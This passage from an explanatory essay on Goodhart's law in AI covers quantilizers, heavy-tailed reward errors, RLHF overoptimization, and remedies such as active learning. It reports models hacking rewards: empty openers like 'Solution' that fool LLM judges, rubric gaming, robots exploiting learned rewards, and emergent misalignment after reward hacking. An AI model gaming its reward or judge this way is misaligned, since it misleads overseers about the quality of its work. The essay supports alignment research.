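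The unselected tenfold shift and the best of ten have the same worst case, but their error rates usually differ. Suppose a change of camera leaves only a tenth of the training distribution in use, and which tenth is unrelated to the classifier's errors. On average it contains a tenth of the errors, so the error rate stays at one in a million. The best of ten is wrong ten times in a million, because the errors have the top scores. If the errors had middling scores, a large search would almost never return one, and the best of a million would be safer than a random draw.

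The bound also shows how much testing a search would require. For the bound alone to guarantee that the best of 1,000 samples is wrong less than 1 percent of the time, the true error rate must be below one in 100,000. To establish that with 99 percent confidence, developers would need to test about 460,000 photographs without a single mistake. For the best of a million samples, they would need about 460 million.

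### Inputs that training could never produce

If an input had no chance of appearing in training but does appear in use, w is infinite and the bound allows any error rate. A molecular smiley face is such an input, since nobody could have photographed one. Levels with the coin moved were also such inputs for the CoinRun agents, and the agents generally failed on them even though nobody had searched for those levels. The best of 1,000 samples in the example above is wrong only one time in a thousand, so new inputs that nobody searched for can cause many more errors than a mild search does.

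A system can still work when w is infinite. Strictly speaking, a new camera may also produce images that had zero probability in training, and a classifier may handle them well. The classifier's inductive bias determines what it does with those images, and w doesn't measure that bias.

A search that builds inputs instead of choosing among samples can leave the training distribution too. Choosing the best of a million portraits would always give a portrait, whereas the image generator produced a picture with no face. Searches that follow gradients can also be far more efficient than sampling. The first network that Gilmer and colleagues trained on the spheres had an error rate below about one in four million. A search that always ended on one of the network's errors would therefore have a w of at least four million, and best-of-n sampling would need millions of draws to match it.

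### Quantilizers

If the danger grows with w, developers could try to build an agent that keeps w small. Jessica Taylor, who was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed such a design, the *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks the actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

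Actions in that top fraction become 1/q times as likely as before, and the rest get probability zero, so w is 1/q. Suppose each action a also has a cost c(a) that the score leaves out and that is never negative. With P now standing for the base distribution,

expected cost = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ P(a)c(a).

Picking from the top 10 percent therefore has at most ten times the expected harm of imitating the base distribution, and picking from the top 1 percent has at most a hundred times. In the smile example, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 is wrong 0.1 percent of the time, about as often as the best of 1,000 samples, and one with q = 0.000001 is always wrong.

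*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes when this guarantee is the best available. The guarantee depends on the base distribution having a low hidden loss on average. The essay *when to use quantilization* defends that assumption by arguing that people may forget to penalize some failures, but should remember to penalize mistakes they often make themselves. If an agent takes even one action that the base distribution never includes, its possible loss is unlimited.

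This can happen to an agent that maximizes its score plus a bonus for humanlike behavior. Such an agent tends to settle on a single action, and if the possible actions form a continuum, any single action had probability zero.

The guarantee also fails if hidden effects can be extremely good as well as extremely bad. The base distribution may look harmless on average only because rare benefits offset rare disasters, and a quantilizer might keep the disasters and discard the benefits. Carey proves that only exact imitation has a guarantee in this case. Repeated choices are also a problem, because ten successive choices from the top tenth can make a particular sequence of actions ten billion times as likely as it was under the base distribution.

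Carey tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot got its reward for leaning forward, and an agent that fully optimized this reward leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers scored higher than the full optimizers on the true measure in all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation, they did substantially better for the hopping robot at q = 0.01 and somewhat worse in the other two tasks.

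### Heavy-tailed errors

The ceiling gives the worst case, but the usual result of strong selection depends on how the largest errors compare with the largest true values. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write a score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. A quantity is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

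For example, suppose V follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If X is independent of V and has the same distribution, true value makes up about half the score of an option that scores above 10, because moderately large values of both V and X are much more likely than an extremely large value of one. Suppose instead that X exceeds any number x above 1 with probability 1/x³. An error above 10 then occurs once in 1,000 options, while a true value above 10 occurs about once in 10²³. Almost every option that scores above 10 therefore has a large error and an ordinary true value. V averages about 0.3 among options that score above 10 and about 0.03 among those that score above 100, compared with 0 for a random option.

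Kwa and colleagues prove a general version. If the errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the selected options falls back to that of a random option as the threshold rises. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart," though the outcome is no worse than not selecting at all. If the errors instead have a light enough tail and true value has no upper limit, the average true value rises without limit. Picking from the top millionth gives a w of one million in both cases, so a developer can't predict the outcome from the size of the shift.

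KL divergence also has a weakness when tails are heavy. Developers commonly penalize it during training to keep a language model close to its starting point. Suppose a model behaves as before, except that it now gives a particular response one time in a thousand instead of one time in 10¹². The KL divergence is only about 0.02, but w for that response is a billion. If the reward model wrongly gives the response a million points, the average reward rises by a thousand. Kwa and colleagues prove that with a heavy-tailed reward, a model can reach any average reward at a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

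Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend penalizing the *chi-squared divergence* instead. This is the average of Q/P − 1 over the cases that arise in use, and it comes to about a million for the same model. If r is the correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward before optimization, they prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²)χ²)],

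with both gains in standard deviations. Take r = 0.9 and normally distributed proxy scores. Choosing at random from the top tenth raises the proxy by about 1.75 and gives a χ² of 9, so the true reward must rise by at least 0.5. Choosing from the top thousandth raises the proxy by about 3.4, but χ² is 999 and the bound no longer guarantees any gain. As with w, the bound says nothing about cases that had no chance of arising before.

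Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 text sequences from a chat model. A search for high-scoring text also found little to exploit. Using the best result 1 percent of the time would have taken a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average score by only a few hundredths of a point. These results are reassuring about this model, but the researchers measured its scores, not its errors, and a stronger search might find more to exploit.

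How far one can safely select on a measure depends heavily on whether its errors have light or heavy tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, estimate how selective one can be before the measure stops being useful. For a measure whose correlation with the goal is 0.99, their rough limit works out at about the top one in 50 billion if the errors are normally distributed. If the errors are heavy-tailed, selecting fewer than the top 14 percent can already be counterproductive, and selecting the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

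Most of these results assume that errors are independent of true value. That is doubtful for smiley faces, where the most overestimated things may be ones that nobody values at all. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if the errors have their heaviest tail where true value is lowest, strong selection can make the outcome worse without limit, even if the errors average zero at every level of true value.

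Without independence, a lighter tail isn't always safer either. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) construct a case in which large errors tend to accompany low true value. Selecting for scores above m reduces the average true value to about (η/m)ᵇ⁻¹, where η is the smallest possible error and a larger b means a lighter, though still heavy, tail. When m is ten times η, the average is about 1/100 for b = 3 and 1/10,000 for b = 5. A very large error is stronger evidence of a low true value when the tail is lighter.

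*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that developers cannot find in advance the point where further optimization becomes harmful, because measuring the errors would require a mathematical statement of the true goal. It treats harmful overoptimization as a plausible default for general-purpose AI and calls for limiting optimization, perhaps by stopping training early or restricting a model's capacity. The first argument is fairly convincing, but the claim about the default is less so, because the theorems cover only particular families of distributions and the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested had scores that looked light-tailed.

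### A difference of degree or of kind?

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, write that optimizing against a learned reward model "effectively constitutes a distributional shift." The reward model may be accurate on its training distribution, but learning moves the agent away from that distribution.

A traffic simulation by Laidlaw and colleagues fits this description well. The proxy reward was the average speed of all vehicles, and the true reward was a short total commute. Under humanlike driving, the two were correlated. But when the researchers trained autonomous cars to maximize average speed, the cars blocked the highway on-ramps, which human drivers almost never do. Traffic on the highway sped up while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. By the true reward, the result was about 25 times as bad as humanlike driving. When the researchers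 added a chi-squared penalty for departing from humanlike driving, the cars did about twice as well as that baseline. This supports the idea that the failure came from the shift, but the penalty also restrains optimization, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of shift and optimization.

The experiments by Karwowski and colleagues are harder to explain as a departure from training data, because the proxy rewards were not learned from data. The researchers made each proxy by mixing a randomly generated true reward with another random reward. In 19.3 percent of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimization grew stronger.

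The explanation is geometric. An agent's possible behaviors form a region with flat walls, and the proxy reward and true reward are directions in it. As long as the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, an agent that starts in the interior and moves toward higher proxy reward also gains true reward. Once the agent reaches a wall, it can only move along that wall, and the direction that still raises the proxy may lower the true reward. The proxy's error in each state stays the same throughout. The agent does change how often it visits each state, which is a kind of distribution shift, but the failure doesn't require the proxy to become less accurate in unfamiliar states.

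Optimization is mathematically a distribution shift, because any search produces some distribution of inputs. But a search for high scores specifically favors inputs that the classifier overrates. A change of population can expose a classifier that labels smiling men "not smile," while a search for the highest smile scores would pass over those photographs and return images that it overrates. A developer can therefore reasonably hope that a shift that doesn't select inputs by score will miss most of a classifier's rare errors, but can't assume the same about a search.

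The other difference is that a search gets stronger with more computing power, while the effect of a new camera doesn't depend on computing power. Suppose the developers of the smile classifier reduce its errors a thousandfold, to one wrong acceptance in a billion. Under any tenfold shift, the error rate is now at most one in 100 million. But if a search also uses a thousand times as many samples as before, a billion instead of a million, its result is again wrong 63 percent of the time.

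## Training an agent against a learned reward

In 2001, Hibbard proposed teaching a simple machine to recognize happiness from examples, keeping what it learned fixed, and using that as the reward for more intelligent machines. Developers of language models follow the same steps in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Experiments on RLHF are therefore closer than those on CoinRun or the Go programs to what Hibbard and Yudkowsky were arguing about.

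### From human choices to a reward

In RLHF, a language model writes two responses to the same prompt and a person chooses the better one. A reward model then learns to give each response a score r that predicts these choices. The usual formula is

P(people prefer A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))),

so a response that scores 2 points higher than another should win 88 percent of the time. The developers then fix the reward model and train the language model against it.

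Hibbard meant the learned judgment to be permanent, and he set no limit on how hard the later machines would pursue it. Optimization in RLHF is much weaker. Training stops after a limited number of steps, and the language model can raise its score only by writing different text. Developers can discard a model that turns out badly, so Yudkowsky's premise about lost control doesn't apply. They can also collect more comparisons during training and fit a new reward model to them, much as Hibbard's 2004 revision let the recognizer keep learning.

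Hibbard's plan also had no equivalent of the KL penalty that developers often add to RLHF. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give the ideal result of such training. If the starting model writes response y with probability π₀(y), the trained model writes it with probability proportional to

π₀(y) · exp(λ r(y)),

where a larger λ means a weaker penalty and stronger optimization.

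A small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* shows what this can do. A model has three possible responses to a prompt. The first has a true quality of 0.9 and a learned score of 0.62, the second has a quality of 0.6 and a score of 0.48, and the model writes each of them 49 percent of the time. The third has a quality of only 0.4 but a score of 0.64, because it sets off a spurious part of the reward, and the model writes it 2 percent of the time. Applying the formula gives these averages:

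| λ | Share of the third response | Average learned score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 percent | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 7 percent | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 23 percent | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 200 | 69 percent | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 400 | 99 percent | 0.64 | 0.40 |

The learned score rises throughout training, but more and more slowly. True quality rises while training replaces the second response with the first, then falls as the third takes over. Researchers call this later stage *overoptimization*. The model wrote the third response one time in fifty from the start, so nothing in the example is new to it. The learned score would also do well on an ordinary test, picking the better response in about 92 percent of pairs of different responses drawn from the starting model.

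### The founding measurement

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured such curves in language models. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. For each of 100,000 pairs of responses, they labeled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They kept a tenth of these comparisons for validation and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

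They then optimized a language model of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, either by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning, and checked the results with the gold model. The gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fit the gold scores well:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

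The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. Roughly, α measures how fast the gold score improves at first, and β measures how strongly further optimization counteracts that improvement.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak comes at a KL divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 samples per prompt. The gain would disappear at a KL divergence of 25, or about 200 billion samples, so best-of-n sampling would rarely get that far. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using runs of up to 1,000 samples, and it then accurately predicted the results of a run of up to 60,000. This is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

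Larger reward models allowed more optimization before the peak. For reinforcement learning, the researchers could use the same α for every size of reward model, while β fell smoothly as size increased. The peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), so a modest fall in β moves it to a much larger d. If α is 1, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the KL divergence at the peak from about 7 to about 20.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, whereas training on four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two proxies with equal validation loss withstand optimization equally well, whether they reached that loss through more data or a larger model. They could not find as clean a rule for the effect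 of data as for that of model size.

Hibbard's plan paired a weak recognizer with a much stronger optimizer. The nearest equivalent in these experiments was a 6-billion-parameter language model trained against a 12-million-parameter proxy. This model started from a better position than the 1.2-billion-parameter model and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This is mildly reassuring, since a larger model might be expected to exploit the proxy sooner. However, the researchers compared only two sizes, and neither model was capable enough to manipulate its reward model deliberately.

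### What the penalty and fresh labels achieved

In these experiments, the KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. It kept the language model closer to its starting point, but at any given distance, the gold score was no higher than without the penalty. The proxy score was higher, so the gap between the two scores widened. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

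They did not run an experiment with fresh labels, but their formula gives an estimate. Suppose developers cover the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, and α and β stay the same. The total gold score is then

k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Fresh labels therefore add βd log k. Going from one stage to two adds as much as going from two to four, and the formula must break down when the stages become very short. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that retraining slows overoptimization, with smaller gains from each round.

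Training methods that adjust the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold score and found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fit these methods, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve.

### Separating selection from novelty

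The best-of-n experiments isolate the effect of optimization pressure unusually well, because the candidate responses come from the same language model that produced the proxies' training responses. Raising n from 1 to 1,000 strengthens the selection but leaves the source of the candidates and the proxy's errors on them unchanged. The stronger selection must therefore be what lowers the gold score between the peak and the end of the curve.

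Novelty can still be part of the explanation, because selection favors responses that were rare in the training data. Regressional Goodhart with normally distributed noise would not make the gold score fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better, which is true for ordinary lengths, and selection would then favor answers too long for the rule to hold. In this account, selecting for high scores makes the responses unusual, as Yudkowsky's later writing on Goodhart's Curse describes.

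The experiments show much less about whether a learned concept matches what people want. The gold model is itself a reward model trained on human choices, so it also diverges from what people want. A response that both models overrated would count as a success. This is a real risk because the gold model and the proxies share an architecture. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that correlation between reward models might keep the results from carrying over to people. They also point out that what people choose can differ from what they intend. In an earlier experiment, for example, a robotic hand learned from human feedback to place itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball.

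A falling gold score is only one possible result of an imperfect reward. If a reward model adds the same number of points to every response's score, the ranking stays the same and selection does no damage. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses this example and describes other patterns that theory allows, including steady improvement, an immediate decline, and a decline followed by an improvement.

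### Accurate rewards that teach the wrong behavior

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested whether a reward model with low test error produces a good agent. They used three simulated robot tasks with known true rewards. An expert program performed each task with varying amounts of random error. They paired the attempts and labeled the one with the higher true reward as better. A neural network learned a reward from 52,326 of these comparisons. They then trained one agent on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

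| Task | Test accuracy of the learned reward | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6 percent | 10 percent | 83 percent |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6 percent | 60 percent | 99 percent |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8 percent | 1 percent | 97 percent |

The difference came from errors in the learned reward, not from poor training of the agents. In every task, the learned reward gave a higher score to the agent trained on it than to the agent that performed the task well, so reinforcement learning had found behavior that the learned reward favored.

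In most of the feeding robot's recorded attempts, for example, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward network learned to reward a small signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth, rather than a small distance. The two measures agree in front of the face, but the signed difference keeps falling below zero once the spoon passes the mouth, so the network rewards moving the spoon behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, fast movement correlated slightly with success in the recorded attempts, and the agent folded its arm and spun at high speed.

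Test accuracy was a poor predictor of these failures. When the researchers made some of the preferences noisy, a reward with 99.5 percent validation accuracy produced worse behavior than one with 98.5 percent accuracy that was trained on less data. Compared with rewards learned without noise, rewards learned from noisy preferences could be closer to the true reward on the recorded attempts but further from it in the situations the agents reached during training. Validation could not detect this because it used attempts similar to the recorded ones.

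The CoinRun researchers had to move the coin to expose what the agent had learned, but Tien and colleagues did not have to change the task. Their learned reward was wrongly high in some states, and optimizing it led the robots to those states. Their experiment is therefore closer to the smile maximizer, whose failure also involves both novelty and optimization.

### Empty answers that pass for correct ones

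Many developers now use a language model as the judge. In mathematics, for example, the judge compares an answer with a reference solution and replies yes or no, and each yes earns a reward. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered that such a judge can be fooled when one of their own training runs collapsed. The model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), while its KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply. It had stopped solving problems and wrote only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept accepting as correct.

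The researchers then tried ten empty responses, including a colon and a blank space, on a range of judges and five sets of questions. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted them 67 percent of the time on average. GPT-4o accepted them 15 percent of the time, but it accepted one opener on 54 percent of a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. On average, OpenAI's o1 accepted the empty responses 6 percent of the time and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet accepted them 12 percent of the time.

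Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was a good judge of ordinary answers. It agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did and scored 94 percent on a public test of judging. But nobody trying to answer a mathematics question would submit a colon, so a test made of genuine attempts would not reveal the flaw, which emerged during training without anyone looking for it.

In this case the repair was easy. Zhao and colleagues took the first sentences of 20,000 solutions, labeled them as wrong answers, and added them to the 160,000 examples used to train a judge. The smaller of their two new judges accepted the ten empty responses about 0.1 percent of the time on average, and it agreed with people no less than before. None of the ten had been among the added examples, so the judge learned more than a list of forbidden phrases. However, the tests used a fixed list of strings, and a new round of training against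 the judge might find other weaknesses.

### Which flaw training finds first

A judge can have many flaws, and training will not necessarily find the worst. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, studied 14 kinds of empty or meaningless answer. They reasoned that training can reinforce an exploit only if the model writes it and the judge accepts it. They therefore defined a pattern's *exposure* as

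exposure = responses per training step × share that use the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts.

The runs used 256 responses per step. If a model writes one pattern 2 percent of the time and the judge accepts it 60 percent of the time, the exposure is about 3.1 accepted responses per step. If the model writes another pattern only 0.5 percent of the time and the judge accepts it 90 percent of the time, the exposure is about 1.2. The first pattern should become common sooner, even though the second is the more serious flaw in the judge.

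The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, against seven judges. It almost never wrote these patterns on its own (19 times in 174,760 responses), so they first taught it to write each one at a chosen rate. In 12 of the 36 main runs, the model learned to exploit the judge. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6. The researchers then set up six further runs in which exposure and one of its two components led to different predictions, and recorded their prediction before training. The prediction based on exposure was correct in all six.

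Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems. The training method compares eight responses to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If seven honest attempts fail and one empty answer passes, the empty answer is strongly reinforced. On an easy problem, most honest attempts also pass, so the empty answer is reinforced only slightly.

These results support the view that RLHF is safer than Hibbard's plan partly because its search is limited. A model that never writes an exploit cannot learn it from reward, and Lyu and colleagues saw no exploitation within 300 steps in three runs without seeding. This protection is incomplete, since Zhao's model found its openers on its own, and it may weaken as training continues. In several of Lyu's runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more often became more common than the first. Once most responses use an accepted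 exploit, another pattern can spread only if the judge accepts it more often, so longer training can lead a model to exploit the judge's more serious flaws.

### Measurements with stronger models

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how much optimization a given number of comparisons can support. In 2026, Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, and for each proxy chose the n, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score.

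They also proved a ceiling for a simplified model in which true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ:

gain in true quality ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the KL divergence that the developers allow, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a prompt. If every response is relevant, the gain is at most 3.9 standard deviations with a thousand comparisons and 5.4 with a million, so a thousand times as much data raises the limit by less than 40 percent. The theory suggests letting K grow in step with log(pM), which for best-of-n means raising n roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons, M.

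The measured peaks closely fit a curve based on √(log M) and clearly ruled out growth proportional to M or √M. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on log M fit almost as well, so the exact form is less certain than the diminishing returns. The experiment used sampling and a mathematical approximation of reinforcement learning, without training a language model against the proxies.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions. Each question had a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good answer, and a judge decided which criteria an answer met. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in one set of runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in another. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers for comparison, but their grades did not affect the training.

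With the weaker judge, the training score rose sharply, while the panel's score improved much less and then leveled off. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that the whole panel rejected. This share rose from 39 to 65 percent for medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent for science questions. On a separate medical benchmark, performance peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed much the same pattern as the main 7-billion-parameter model. As in Gao's experiments, larger models did not exploit the judge noticeably more.

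The stronger judge reduced the problem considerably. The panel rejected 15 to 21 percent of newly credited medical criteria and 19 to 28 percent of scientific ones, with no upward trend. But the kinds of error hardly changed. Both judges gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, left a required point unstated, or merely addressed the right topic.

Even a judge that applied the rubric perfectly might have rewarded worse answers, because the developers had left important qualities out of it. Strong judges preferred the model trained with the stronger judge to the one from before training when they used the rubric, but they preferred the earlier model when they assessed overall quality without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant.

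Average performance can also hide a failure. *CriticHack* (2026) studied robots trained on rewards from models that interpret images, and used the simulator's records to check what the robots did. Overall task success rose during training while one kind of failure became more common. Watching for a fall in the average, like the one in Gao's curves, would not have revealed this problem.

### Hand-written rewards

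In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) found one of the largest drops in performance, but their reward was not learned from labels. They trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded it for the number of citations, the number of legal terms and the length of the answer. Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50 percent, no better than guessing, to 7.2 percent.

The share of responses with a properly formatted yes or no fell from 90 to 10.9 percent, which accounts for the whole loss of accuracy. Training limited each response to 256 tokens and asked for the answer at the end, but the reward favored longer responses than that. Responses grew until they reached the limit, which may have cut off the answer. The result also comes from a single training run.

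The experiment shows how optimization exploits a poor measure, but it provides little evidence about concepts learned from examples, because its measure was not learned. The program correctly counted citations and words, as it was written to do, and no number of labeled examples would have changed the count.

### Exploits that spread

A model that learns to exploit its reward may also behave differently in settings unrelated to that reward. Here optimization pressure is followed by distribution shift. Optimization finds inputs that the reward scores wrongly, and training reinforces the exploit. The model is then given unrelated prompts, which nobody chose for their scores, and its behavior depends on how it generalizes from what it learned.

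*Emergent misalignment* is broad misbehavior that follows narrow training. The blog post *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* recounts the original experiments by Betley and colleagues (2025), in which language models trained on examples of insecure code gave malicious advice and asserted that humans should be enslaved. The models learned by imitating examples rather than by optimizing a reward, so the experiments tested only whether bad behavior spreads to new settings.

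According to the post, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found strong and consistent emergent misalignment in experiments that used real coding environments from Anthropic's production training. They also trained the model on synthetic documents, a technique that Højmark and colleagues later used on o3. The post's own experiments used only reinforcement learning and found much less misalignment. The model learned exploits for particular situations and sometimes found new ones in unfamiliar environments, but it did not become broadly misaligned. Its learned behavior barely generalized beyond seeking success or reward where that was fairly easy.

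The synthetic documents might explain the difference, but so might the choice of models, environments or exploits. Researchers could test this directly by training the same model in the same environments with and without the documents, then testing both versions on the same unrelated prompts.

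## Whether a remedy for one route helps with the other

If optimization pressure were only an extreme form of distribution shift, a method that made a smile classifier more reliable on unfamiliar photographs should also make it harder to exploit. Few researchers have tested this directly, but enough remedies have been tried for each failure to show where a fix for one also helps with the other and where it makes it worse.

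### MIRI's 2016 agenda

In 2016, Taylor and colleagues at MIRI divided the problem of aligning advanced machine-learning systems into eight topics and put the two failures under different ones. They tell the tank parable under *inductive ambiguity identification*. In their view, a good learner would notice that it had never seen a Soviet tank on a cloudy day and would ask about one. They put failures caused by search under both *conservative concepts*, which leave out strange borderline cases, and *mild optimization*, which means pursuing a goal without looking for the most extreme way to achieve it.

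Taylor and colleagues illustrate conservative concepts with an AI system that has to make screwdrivers after seeing 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. The simplest rule that separates the two sets may also accept extremely tiny screwdrivers, which the system might produce because they are cheaper to make. The narrowest possible rule fails too, because it accepts only the 10,000 screwdrivers in the training set, and the system cannot copy any of them exactly. The developers want a rule between these two, but Taylor and colleagues admit that it isn't yet clear what would count as a reasonable one.

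Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* gives a version with numbers. Someone says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. Both "odd numbers" and "odd numbers from 3 to 19" fit these answers. A system searching for the largest member of the category will return an enormous odd number under the first rule and 19 under the second.

A narrower concept leaves less for a search to exploit, but it can also make failures under distribution shift more common. For example, a conservative smile classifier would probably label more smiling men "not smile," because it accepts only smiles that resemble the ones in its training set.

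Mild optimization, for which quantilizers are one proposal, changes only the search, so it would not have helped the army's network. It is also hard to specify. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that must make at least 1,234,567 paper clips with 99.9 percent certainty and may stop at the first plan that qualifies. That plan might be to make as many paper clips as physically possible.

The agenda suggests that developers could address both distribution shift and optimization pressure by defining the conservative concept as everything the learner classifies as unambiguously positive. A detector of ambiguous cases would then also protect against a search, if it recognized the ambiguities that the search would exploit.

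### Asking about ambiguous cases

In *active learning*, the system chooses which examples people should label. In the ideal case, which Jessica Taylor described in 2015, the system keeps every rule that fits the labels so far and looks for an input that half of these rules accept and half reject. Each answer eliminates half the rules, so about 20 questions are enough to find the right one among a million. One labeled photograph of a tank in sunshine would be enough to distinguish the rule "tank" from the rule "cloudy day".

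The questions can also cover extreme outcomes before any system brings them about. In one of Taylor's examples, a programmer says that removing a tumor is good, which fits two possible rules, that cancer is bad and that healthy years of life are good. The system then asks whether killing everyone would be good, since that would also end cancer. When the programmer says no, only the second rule still fits.

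Active learning becomes slow when the remaining rules differ only on isolated photographs. Suppose the remaining rules are the correct one and a million variants, each wrong about a different photograph. A question about one photograph can eliminate at most one variant, so the system may need about a million questions. This hardly matters when photographs are unselected, because the one that a variant gets wrong will almost never turn up, but a search could go straight to it. Active learning therefore works well on the broad confusions that cause trouble under distribution shift, but badly on the rare errors that a search exploits.

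*KWIK learning* (short for "knows what it knows") avoids this problem by answering only when all the rules that still fit the data agree, and otherwise asking a person. If one of those rules is correct, every answer the system gives must be right, however the input arose, so a search for wrong answers would find none. Taylor and colleagues point out that the guarantee depends on this condition, and that efficient versions of the method exist only for simple sets of rules. They left open how to extend it to neural networks.

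*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* describes a similar agent, developed with the AI researcher Marcus Hutter. The agent keeps a set of plausible models of the world and judges each plan by the model in which it turns out worst. If a human mentor seems likely to do better than the agent's best plan, the agent lets the mentor act. With high probability, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will never be the first to cause any event up to a chosen level of complexity. The proof assumes only that the true environment is among the agent's models.

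In theory, one remedy can address both failures, even for an agent that maximizes. But the design would take far too much computation to run, and an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might never become much more capable than people.

### One human choice in CoinRun

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) used disagreement between rules to repair the agents that ran past the coin in *CoinRun*. Their agent first trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without reward. A proprietary algorithm called ACE compared the two sets of levels and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person chose between them by looking at one typical image for each, and the agent trained for another 100,000 steps on its own estimate of the chosen reward.

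The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 new levels with the coin in a random place:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.5 percent |
| Standard training | 59.1 percent |
| ACE, maximizing the average of the two rewards | 65.4 percent |
| ACE, with one human choice | 71.7 percent |

The human choice answered a single well-chosen question of the kind Taylor had in mind, and it clearly helped. The agent still missed the coin in 28 percent of levels, though it may have died in some of them. ACE also needed levels with the coin moved before it could separate the two rewards, so it can correct for a shift that has already begun but may not prepare an agent for one in advance.

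The last stage put some optimization pressure on a learned reward, but for only 100,000 steps, compared with 200 million in the original training. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the estimated reward would withstand stronger optimization.

### Training on what a search finds

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) applies adversarial training, the standard defense for image classifiers, to reward models and to models that rank search results. Some of its attacks swap words or characters to make a rejected response score higher than the one people preferred. Others insert unrelated sentences into good responses to see whether the score goes up.

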